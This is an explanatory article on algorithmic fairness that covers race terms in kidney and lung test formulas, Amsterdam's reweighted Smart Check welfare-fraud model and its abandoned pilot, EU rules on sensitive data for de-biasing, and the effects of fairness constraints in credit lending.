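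Neither change has visibly affected deaths among people waiting. Deaths fell in every racial group, and Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference between black and other candidates after the policy started.

The gain may also be temporary. HCPLive reports that the rise has flattened in newer OPTN data. This fits how the credits work, since they move people up only once and the supply of candidates who lost time under the old formula will eventually run out. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told the outlet that the policy had made up for a past injustice and that the remaining problem was getting people onto the list.

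### Who missed out

To receive a credit, a candidate needs an old blood test that proves the lost waiting time. At one transplant centre, 109 of the 274 black patients eligible for review received credits, while 104 had no suitable laboratory record (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Nationally, 32% of black candidates' listings received a credit in the first year, and the share varied between centres. Jesse Schold, who led the national research, suggests in Glasgow's *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (2026) that some centres may have searched better for old results and that patients with better access to care probably had more of them.

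The correction itself has a selection bias. Black patients who had regular check-ups can prove a delay, but those whose kidneys failed before anyone tested them can't, even though they may have been worse served. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes an OPTN committee's proposal that programmes keep written procedures for finding old results and tell each candidate whether they found any. That might reduce the differences between centres, but it wouldn't help patients who weren't tested before their kidneys failed.

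Some patients are seeking compensation through a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit that helps run the transplant system. They accuse it of prolonging black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race term. The organisation has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

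### When a lower estimate is not an advantage

A lower eGFR helps a patient on the waiting list, but it may not help in other medical decisions. Doctors also use eGFR to set doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, and to judge whether a volunteer is healthy enough to donate a kidney. An estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose or to accepting a donor with weak kidneys, while one that is too low can lead to an ineffective dose or to turning away a healthy donor.

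The formula that does most for equal access to transplants may not be the best one for prescribing. Elaine Ku and colleagues compared two race-free formulas, one based on creatinine alone and one that adds cystatin C, another substance in the blood. The creatinine formula might do the most to narrow racial differences in waiting time before dialysis, while the combined formula still left a difference, according to UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*. Ku said the findings needed confirmation in other groups of patients. Comparing the formulas by waiting time also doesn't show which one comes closer to a patient's true kidney function.

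Race also affected the supply of kidneys. An index of the quality of deceased donors' kidneys rated those from black donors lower until the National Kidney Foundation and others persuaded the authorities to remove race from the formula.

### Lung tests

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools, but Oza reports that dozens of tools still use race. Lung tests show why a new, more accurate formula can still have mixed consequences.

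A lung test compares the amount of air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas set a lower expected amount for black patients, so a black patient and a white patient with identical results could get different diagnoses. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single formula for everyone. This formula is a weighted average of the older race-specific ones, according to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*. It therefore raises the expected amount for black patients and lowers it for white patients.

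*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* recalculated past lung tests with race-neutral equations and found nearly 40% more black patients with restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air. At a hospital that treats many poor patients, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found fewer normal results among black patients and more among white and Hispanic patients.

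More diagnoses are an improvement only if they are correct. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* tested this by following patients over time. Black patients whom the new formula reclassified from normal to abnormal later had much the same course of lung function as black patients whom both formulas classified as abnormal. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those whom both formulas classified as normal. The study covered only one centre, but unlike a count of changed diagnoses, it checked the new categories against how patients' lung function changed.

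A correct diagnosis can still harm the patient. Lung results influence whether someone can see a specialist, have surgery, do certain jobs, get insurance, or receive compensation for damaged lungs. A black worker whose result becomes abnormal under the new formula might win a payment they would have been denied under the old one, or lose a job that requires healthy lungs. A white worker whose result becomes normal might be denied the payment but qualify for the job. The equal opportunity gap doesn't reflect these mixed effects, because using it means assuming that being flagged is either good for everyone or bad for everyone.

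### What made the effects measurable

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the source of the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and medical records showing how ill the patients were. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for commercial software. The kidney formula was even easier to study because it was public, its results fed into a rule with a fixed threshold, and hospital staff could rerun it on old blood tests to identify the people it had delayed. A national registry then recorded who received a transplant, and candidates of other races served as a comparison group.

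Newer medical AI meets fewer of these conditions. A model that reads scans or doctors' notes has no race term to delete, and the scans can act as proxies, as the chest X-rays did in Ceccon and colleagues' tests. A language model that writes advice instead of a score may also have no threshold, so a hospital would struggle to list the patients who would have been treated differently. Changing the label is still possible for any model that predicts a recorded outcome, if a better record of illness than the cost of care is available.

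*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted in 2024 that researchers had not agreed on a numerical method for routinely testing whether the models hospitals use produce biased results. Khazanchi and colleagues warned of efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the US Renal Data System, a national database on kidney disease, which would make it harder to tell whether the gap in transplants was widening again.

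## Amsterdam's welfare model: reweighting the training data

The city of Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. To reduce bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training but kept the label the model learned to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues had corrected a medical model by changing its label.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm for spotting fraud in childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over it in 2021. City officials wanted to investigate fewer people, be right about them more often and avoid bias, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

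### How Smart Check scored applicants

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check would eventually replace the caseworker's initial review.

The model used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

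The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. The model therefore learned from staff's opinions of people they had already found suspicious.

### Which wrong flags to count

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

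| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

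Even when the chosen measure is equal for both groups, applicants who did not need investigation can be more likely to be wrongly flagged in one group than in the other. The percentages in the table imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones to need investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, those flags would have fallen on the remaining 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants, giving them a 35% and 26% chance of a wrong flag, respectively. Under the incompatibility results, some such gap is almost unavoidable when the groups' true rates are this far apart.

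The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

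### How reweighting works

A record with a weight of 2 counts double in training. The standard method, which Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, set out with a small example, gives every combination of group and label its own weight:

weight = number of records expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number of records

Suppose a city has 100 past cases, 60 involving Western nationals and 40 involving non-Western nationals. Staff labelled 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating. Half of all cases have that label, so if it were unrelated to nationality, 30 Western and 20 non-Western cases would have it.

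| Past cases | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Western, not worthy | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 10 | 20 | 2 |

With these weights, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group. The model still does not use nationality as an input. But features that are more common among non-Western applicants now appear less often with the investigation-worthy label, so they raise the score less.

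Amsterdam adjusted the weights in its training data in the same directions, but corrected only for nationality. In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Other gaps remained or grew. Men still received more wrong flags than women. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the incompatibility results. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

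The standard formula also equalises something different from what the city wanted to equalise. It evens out how often each group has the positive label in the training data, which doesn't guarantee equal shares of wrong flags from the finished model. Saini and colleagues compared the formula with an automated search that tried many sets of weights and combined the best. Across eleven datasets, the search helped most when the goal was equal selection rates, and less when the goal was to miss true cases equally often in each group.

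### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on benefits.

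The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

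### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low, since the training data had contained far more cases worth investigating than real life does. As a rough illustration, if half the training cases needed investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of real applicants need investigation and nothing else differs, those odds are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.10. An applicant who scores 0.56 then has about a 9% chance of needing investigation, and the city would have had to set the threshold near 0.94 to keep that chance at 56%. The 7% counts only applicants whom caseworkers flagged, so the true share may have been higher.

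A low threshold produces more wrong flags overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why the groups swapped places. Reweighting could have overcorrected for nationality if the link between nationality and the label was weaker among the pilot's applicants than among people in the training data. Everyone in the training data had been under investigation, while the pilot covered all incoming applications.

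This can't easily explain the reversal between men and women. The city did not reweight by gender, and in its tests men still received more wrong flags than women after the reweighting. Something else must have changed between those tests and the pilot.

A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application needed no investigation, so a change in their standards could have moved the gaps even if the model's flags had stayed the same. Chance could also have moved the gaps. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figures would be 195 and 160, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in thirty.

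The data the city released can't settle the matter. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them counts. The counts cover both versions of the model and divide applicants in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report.

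The counts also can't show how the model treated migrant women, for example, because they divide applicants by one trait at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by migration background could leave such combined groups worse off without anyone noticing.

### The caseworkers it would have replaced

The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, as the model did in the pilot. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers do the flagging.

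It isn't clear whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still claims, based on tests from before the pilot, that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

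Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, agreed that the old process discriminated but had opposed the model anyway. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

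### When corrections work in controlled tests

Amsterdam knew only what its staff had concluded about applicants, not which ones truly deserved investigation. Legast and colleagues, who knew the fair outcomes in their tests, found reweighting less reliable against label bias than against selection bias. It mostly helped, but several other methods did better, and it reduced accuracy when the labels were heavily biased. Amsterdam's data probably had selection bias, because staff chose whom to investigate, and label bias, because staff also judged the results. The study tested each bias separately, so it doesn't show how well reweighting works when both are present.

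Selection bias in the test data made results misleading, just as biased labels did. On the biased test data, reweighting appeared to lower accuracy and leave the gap in selection rates open, but on the fair data it raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. Two methods that change labels or decisions appeared to close the gap on the biased data, but the fair data showed that they had reversed it. Amsterdam saw a similar reversal, although it had reweighted its training data rather than changed labels or decisions.

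Corrections can perform worse when data is deliberately corrupted. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) used a program to create damaging patterns of label errors and selection bias, with a corruption budget of 10%. It measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On clean data, all four corrections tested, including reweighting, scored at least 0.47. Under selection bias, the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness scored 0.35. Real data may not contain such damaging patterns, so these results are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

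Small differences between datasets can change the effect of a fairness practice. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026), Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues estimated which variables in a dataset influence which others, then generated similar datasets from slightly different versions of those relationships. In one version of a US income dataset, leaving out some features widened the equal opportunity gap by up to 15 percentage points. In another, which reversed the direction of influence between gender and occupation, leaving out features narrowed the gap every time. They also tested two popular methods that adjust a finished model's decisions, and neither had consistent effects in most cases.

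*FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic and real clinical data. Only a minority of the runs that used a single method improved fairness, and many brought no benefit or widened gaps between subgroups. A disappointing pilot is therefore not unusual, and if the applicants, labels or threshold change after a city tests a correction, the city has good reason to test it again.

### Equally fair models can change different decisions

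Even a successful correction doesn't settle which people should get a different decision. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) corrected models on five datasets with several methods, tuned to reach similar accuracy and fairness. Of the people whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had a changed decision under all of them.

This is a strict measure, because a person is excluded if even one method gives a different result. The methods also changed very different numbers of decisions. In a credit dataset, one changed 0.4% of them on average and another 18%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2%. But that difference is also concerning, because two models with similar scores can affect very different numbers of people.

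Chance also affects whose decisions a single method changes. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times. On the US income data, a method that builds fairness into training changed about 19% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Another method, which flips decisions that the model is unsure about, involves no randomness and changed the same 11% each time.

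Whether an investigator visits a welfare applicant could therefore depend on a random number used in training. The researchers recommend checking how many decisions a correction changes, in which direction, and for whom, as well as how it alters the overall approval rate and which subgroups it leaves out. A city could run these checks before choosing among models that score equally well.

### Sensitive data and EU law

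A model can run without data on anyone's nationality, but reweighting requires the nationality of every person in the training data. Measuring the result also requires it for the people in the test data. How complete and accurate this information has to be depends on the method.

*FairSplit* (2026) proposes a different correction and tests it on face photographs with missing or wrong records of the protected trait. An ordinary model had a gap of 52.8 percentage points in selection rates. The correction reduced the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the training photos had no record of the trait, and to 46.5 when 70% had none. Wrong records did more damage than missing ones. The gap was 28.3 points when 10% of the records were wrong, and the benefit disappeared when 30% were wrong. Guessing people's ethnicity from their names could therefore be worse than leaving some records blank.

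EU data protection law generally forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so Amsterdam could correct for nationality more easily than for ethnicity. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines an exception in the original AI Act, Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias.

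The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of other AI systems can now use the exception too, as can organisations that use a system someone else built. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and must meet all of these conditions:

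- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and security measures include replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
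- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The deletion rule could cause problems in a case like Amsterdam's. The city thought it had corrected the bias before the pilot, and it found out that it hadn't only because it could still compare groups afterwards. A city using ethnicity data might have to delete it after the first apparent success, then justify collecting it again to check the live system. Such limits exist to protect privacy. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the exception clearly confined and allow it only where strictly necessary, National Law Review reports.

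Most organisations can choose whether to use Article 4a. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that it creates no general obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias under a separate part of the AI Act. However, the new law postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that govern access to essential services, which would probably include a model like Smart Check. The general data protection rules may also change. Rudl's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a separate package of amendments in October 2026.

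## Lending: when equal approval rules help or harm borrowers

A flag from Amsterdam's model could only burden the applicant who received it, but a loan can help or harm the borrower. A borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record, which makes the next loan harder to get. Many fairness rules for credit are still meant to even out approvals between groups, because approval looks like a benefit to whoever gets it.

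### When a loan raises a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this effect. Their illustrative borrower gains 75 points on a credit score by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. If ρ is the chance of repayment, then

expected change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A borrower's expected change in credit score is positive only when ρ, their chance of repaying, is above two thirds. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, its expected profit is proportional to 5ρ − 4, so it lends only when ρ is above 80%. It would therefore refuse someone with a 75% chance of repaying, even though the loan would raise their score by about 19 points on average. It would also refuse someone with a 60% chance, but this protects their score, which would fall by 15 points on average if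 they got the loan.

An equal-approval rule, usually called *demographic parity*, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. If a smaller share of group A than of group B has at least an 80% chance of repaying, the lender has to accept weaker applicants from A. On average, this helps those with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying and harms those below 67%. To see the effect on the whole group, suppose that A has five equal parts with different chances of repaying, and that people without loans keep their scores.

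| Share of A approved | Repayment chance of the last fifth added | Expected change for each of them | Average change across A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 45% | −48.75 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −82.5 | −15 |

A lender that cares only about profit approves the top fifth of group A. An equal-approval rule that raises the rate to between 20% and about 62% increases the group's average score more than profit-seeking would. Between 62% and 82%, the average still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At about 82% the average doesn't change, and above that it falls, which they call *active harm*. Some borrowers can expect to lose points even when the group does better on average than under profit-seeking. At a 60% approval rate, this is true of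 the last fifth to get loans.

### What decides how far the lender goes

Whether an equal approval rate harms borrowers in group A depends heavily on the group's size. Suppose A makes up 18% of the population and B 82%, and the next applicant in line from B has an 85% chance of repaying. Raising the common approval rate then adds more than four profitable loans to B for every loan to A. The lender will keep raising the rate until the next applicant from A has only a 57% chance of repaying and can expect to lose 21 points. If the groups were the same size, the lender would stop at 75%, where a loan still helps the borrower.

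Liu and colleagues proved the general conditions:

- Profit-seeking never lowers a group's average score if every loan that is profitable for the lender also raises the borrower's expected score. That holds here because a default costs the lender four times what it gains from a repayment, and costs the borrower only twice.
- Equal approval beats profit-seeking for group A over some range of group sizes, provided that the profit-seeking lender approves a larger share of B than of A and stops short of the rate that is best for A.
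- Equal approval lowers A's average score if A is a small enough part of the population and if approving A at the rate the lender would choose for B would lower that average.

An *equal opportunity* rule, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, is often more cautious. At some group sizes, equal approval harms group A while equal opportunity helps it. This holds if A's scores have the same distribution as the other group's but shifted down, repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above A's average would not hurt A. With other distributions, the ranking of the two rules can reverse.

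The researchers then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times what it gained from a repaid loan, equal approval lowered the black group's expected average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times the gain, the chance of repayment the lender needed to break even rose to 91%, and neither rule lowered the group's average. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the lender was hypothetical and the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumed.

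The model probably understates the case for intervening because it assumes that a refusal does the applicant no harm and that the lender knows each group's true chance of repayment. If the lender underestimates group A's chance, it lends too little to begin with, and a fairness rule can do more good. Liu and colleagues also suggest the more direct approach of raising group A's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. The lender would then approve people down to the two-thirds mark, or until it reached the limit. To do this, the lender would need a good forecast of how a loan affects the borrower.

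### Many rounds of lending

The model covers a single round. To test a rule's long-term harm on real people, a lender would have to use rules it expected to fail. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) says this would be neither ethically defensible nor compatible with fair-lending regulations. Researchers have therefore relied on simulations, and their results conflict.

In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a fairer model narrowed the gap in approvals over several lending cycles, but the weaker group's credit scores barely improved with either model. *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which simulated several competing lenders, had more encouraging results. Repayment raised borrowers' scores and default lowered them, so applicants likely to repay became easier to recognise, and the equal opportunity gap shrank steadily.

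Easier approval might help a disadvantaged group advance, or it might weaken the motivation to become a better credit risk. The same fairness rule can have opposite effects depending on which reaction is stronger, according to researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, applicants who thought they had been refused unfairly could stop applying. Without any fairness rule, the system seemed to become fairer over time only because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out and were no longer counted.

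Lenders also see repayment only for the people they approve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) found that existing fairness methods could not correct unfairness in the whole population when the other outcomes were missing. A new method that accounted for the missing outcomes was as fair as one given everyone's outcomes, though this was again in a simulation, with credit scores from 1 to 10.

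### How fairness software levels down

The harm in Liu's model comes from lending too much to the group that the rule is meant to help. A fairness rule can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, which is called leveling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that leveling down is the normal result of how researchers enforce fairness.

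An equal-approval rule requires the same approval rate for each group but doesn't specify that rate. Approving everyone, no one or 40% of each group would all satisfy it, so the software picks the most accurate option. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the software turns some borderline refusals in the worse-off group into approvals and some borderline approvals in the better-off group into refusals. Raising the worse-off group's approval rate all the way to the better-off group's would mean overriding more certain predictions.

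Their main example is a cancer-screening model that misses more cases among black patients. Marking more borderline black patients as high risk finds more cancers but requires extra scans, and marking even more of them eventually produces too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the software can still close it by marking some white patients as low risk, which helps no one and leaves cancers undiagnosed.

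Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used fairness toolkits on their makers' own examples. One example applied reweighting, the method Amsterdam chose, to German credit records. This raised the approval rate for women and lowered it for men. The other toolkit showed the same pattern on US income data under three different fairness rules. Standard reports give only the size of the gap between groups, so a user would not have seen that one group's rate had fallen. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't show whether the men's losses were avoidable. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend, refusing some men frees money to lend to women.

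Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. For example, a model must find at least 80% of cancers in each group. In lending, the effect would depend on which rate has a minimum. A minimum approval rate could push a lender below the two-thirds mark, just as equal approval can. Requiring lenders to approve a minimum share of each group's good borrowers would carry less of that risk.

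### When one or both groups lose

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) worked out in *Fairness May Backfire* when levelling down must happen. They analysed the best possible model under each of three rules (equal selection rates, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates), so their results do not depend on particular software or a small sample. They call a group advantaged if it has the higher rate on the measure that the rule equalises before the rule is applied.

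A model that can use group membership sets a different threshold for each group. An equal approval rule then never lowers the disadvantaged group's approval rate or raises the advantaged group's. A stricter rule moves both rates further, and nothing changes if the model already complied. The disadvantaged group can still suffer the harm that Liu and colleagues describe, because its newly approved members are less likely to repay than those the lender had already approved.

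Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity can reduce lending to group A. This happens when the lender approves a smaller share of A than of the other group overall, but a larger share of A's good borrowers. Equal opportunity equalises approval rates among good borrowers, and A is the advantaged group on that measure.

The guarantee no longer holds when the model can't use group membership, as in US credit. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the lender knows only whether each applicant's credit record is long or short.

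| Credit record | Group A | Group B | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 60 | 82% |
| Short | 80 | 40 | 60% |

With a threshold of 80%, the lender approves people with long records, who make up 20% of A and 60% of B. To equalise these rates without knowing who belongs to which group, it has to treat long and short records alike. If each repayment earns 1 unit and each default costs 4, refusing the 80 people with long records costs 8 units, while approving the 120 with short records costs 120. So the lender refuses everyone, and 20 members of A lose their loans. Yang and colleagues call people like these *masked* candidates, because their features are more typical of the other group.

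Now suppose applicants with long credit records have a 95% chance of repaying and those with short records have a 78% chance. Refusing the applicants with long records would cost the lender 60 units, while approving those with short records would cost only 12, so the lender approves everyone. Both groups' approval rates rise, and by Liu's figures the newly approved borrowers' credit scores rise by about 25 points on average.

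The general condition uses two numbers for each set of features. For the equal-approval rule they are

ν = (share of B with these features − share of A with them) / share of all applicants with them

ζ = (chance of repayment − lender's threshold) / ν

Applicants are "B-like" if ν is positive and "A-like" if it is negative. With B as the advantaged group:

- If the highest ζ among B-like applicants is no higher than the lowest among A-like applicants, both groups' rates fall or stay the same.
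- If the lowest ζ among B-like applicants is above the highest among A-like applicants, both groups' rates rise or stay the same.
- If the two ranges overlap in any other way, the theorem guarantees no direction for either group.

In the example, ζ is 0.02 for long records and 0.30 for short ones, so both rates fall. With the higher chances of repayment, ζ is 0.15 for long records and 0.03 for short ones, so both rates rise.

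These conditions are strict. An A-like applicant who is already approved has a negative ζ, so the condition for a general fall can hold only if the lender was approving no A-like applicants. The condition for a general rise can hold only if it was approving every B-like applicant. Most real lenders are probably somewhere in between and would have to check each group's approvals to know who gained.

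### Removing sex from a credit model

In 2019 Apple Card offered a man a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although her credit record was better. New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending law, because the company had not used data on gender. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* uses the case to introduce a study of whether leaving out such data protects women.

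Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, trained models on public data covering more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They simulated three kinds of law: one that lets lenders collect and use gender, as in Singapore; one that lets them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, as in the EU; and one that forbids both, as in the United States for non-mortgage loans.

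A study reported by INSEAD Knowledge measured discrimination by the share of approved applicants in each group who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender is holding women to a higher standard. Leaving gender out of the model increased this discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%. In one simulation, letting the model use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*.

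Suppose, for example, that among applicants with three years' work experience, 86% of women and 76% of men repay, and that men make up 80% of past borrowers. A model that doesn't use gender predicts a 78% repayment rate for everyone in this group, just below the lender's 80% threshold, so the lender refuses the women because the men are riskier. If the lender rebalances the training data so that half the borrowers are women, the prediction rises to 81% and everyone in the group gets a loan, including men on whom the lender expects to lose money.

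The bias arises this way in older statistical models such as logistic regression. In the machine-learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it mainly to the training process, because leaving out gender changed which other features the process built and kept. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

Rebalancing the data reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts. Guessing each applicant's gender from other information worked better. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. A lender that did this would comply with the wording of a ban on gender data but defeat its purpose.

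### Evidence from real loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested for the same problem in loans people had actually taken out. A US online lending platform gave them records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, with every feature its model had used. The platform's software had made all approval and pricing decisions without using race or gender.

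Their test compares the lender's profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return, and a group whose loans earn less is being charged too little for its risk. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The lender had not planned these gaps, since its target returns for black borrowers and for men were among the highest.

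The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same features. This model overestimated the risk of lending to women, as the Home Credit simulations suggested, and underestimated the risk of lending to black borrowers. Leaving out gender and race, both protected traits, therefore hurt women and helped black borrowers. Adding them to the model corrected both errors, but using such a model would break US fair-lending law. It would also tend to make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for black borrowers.

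The evidence that a blind model can misprice loans to women is stronger here than in a simulation, but it comes from one platform and only from people who got loans. The platform had no record of race or gender, so both were estimated from names, with location also used for race. The study measured the lender's earnings rather than changes in borrowers' credit scores, so it doesn't test Liu's model.

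### Equal treatment without a measured gain

All these studies judge a rule by its effect on scores, approvals or prices. Some people think equal treatment matters even if none of these improves. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the philosophical version of this view, though they reject levelling down. Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, so they would consider abolishing public housing an improvement in one respect if access had been unequal. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can agree that levelling down achieves something and still oppose it because the losses are greater.

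Equality can also have benefits that lending data don't record, such as less stigma and less resentment between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues respond that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity. They add that researchers who enforce fairness rules rarely measure these effects.

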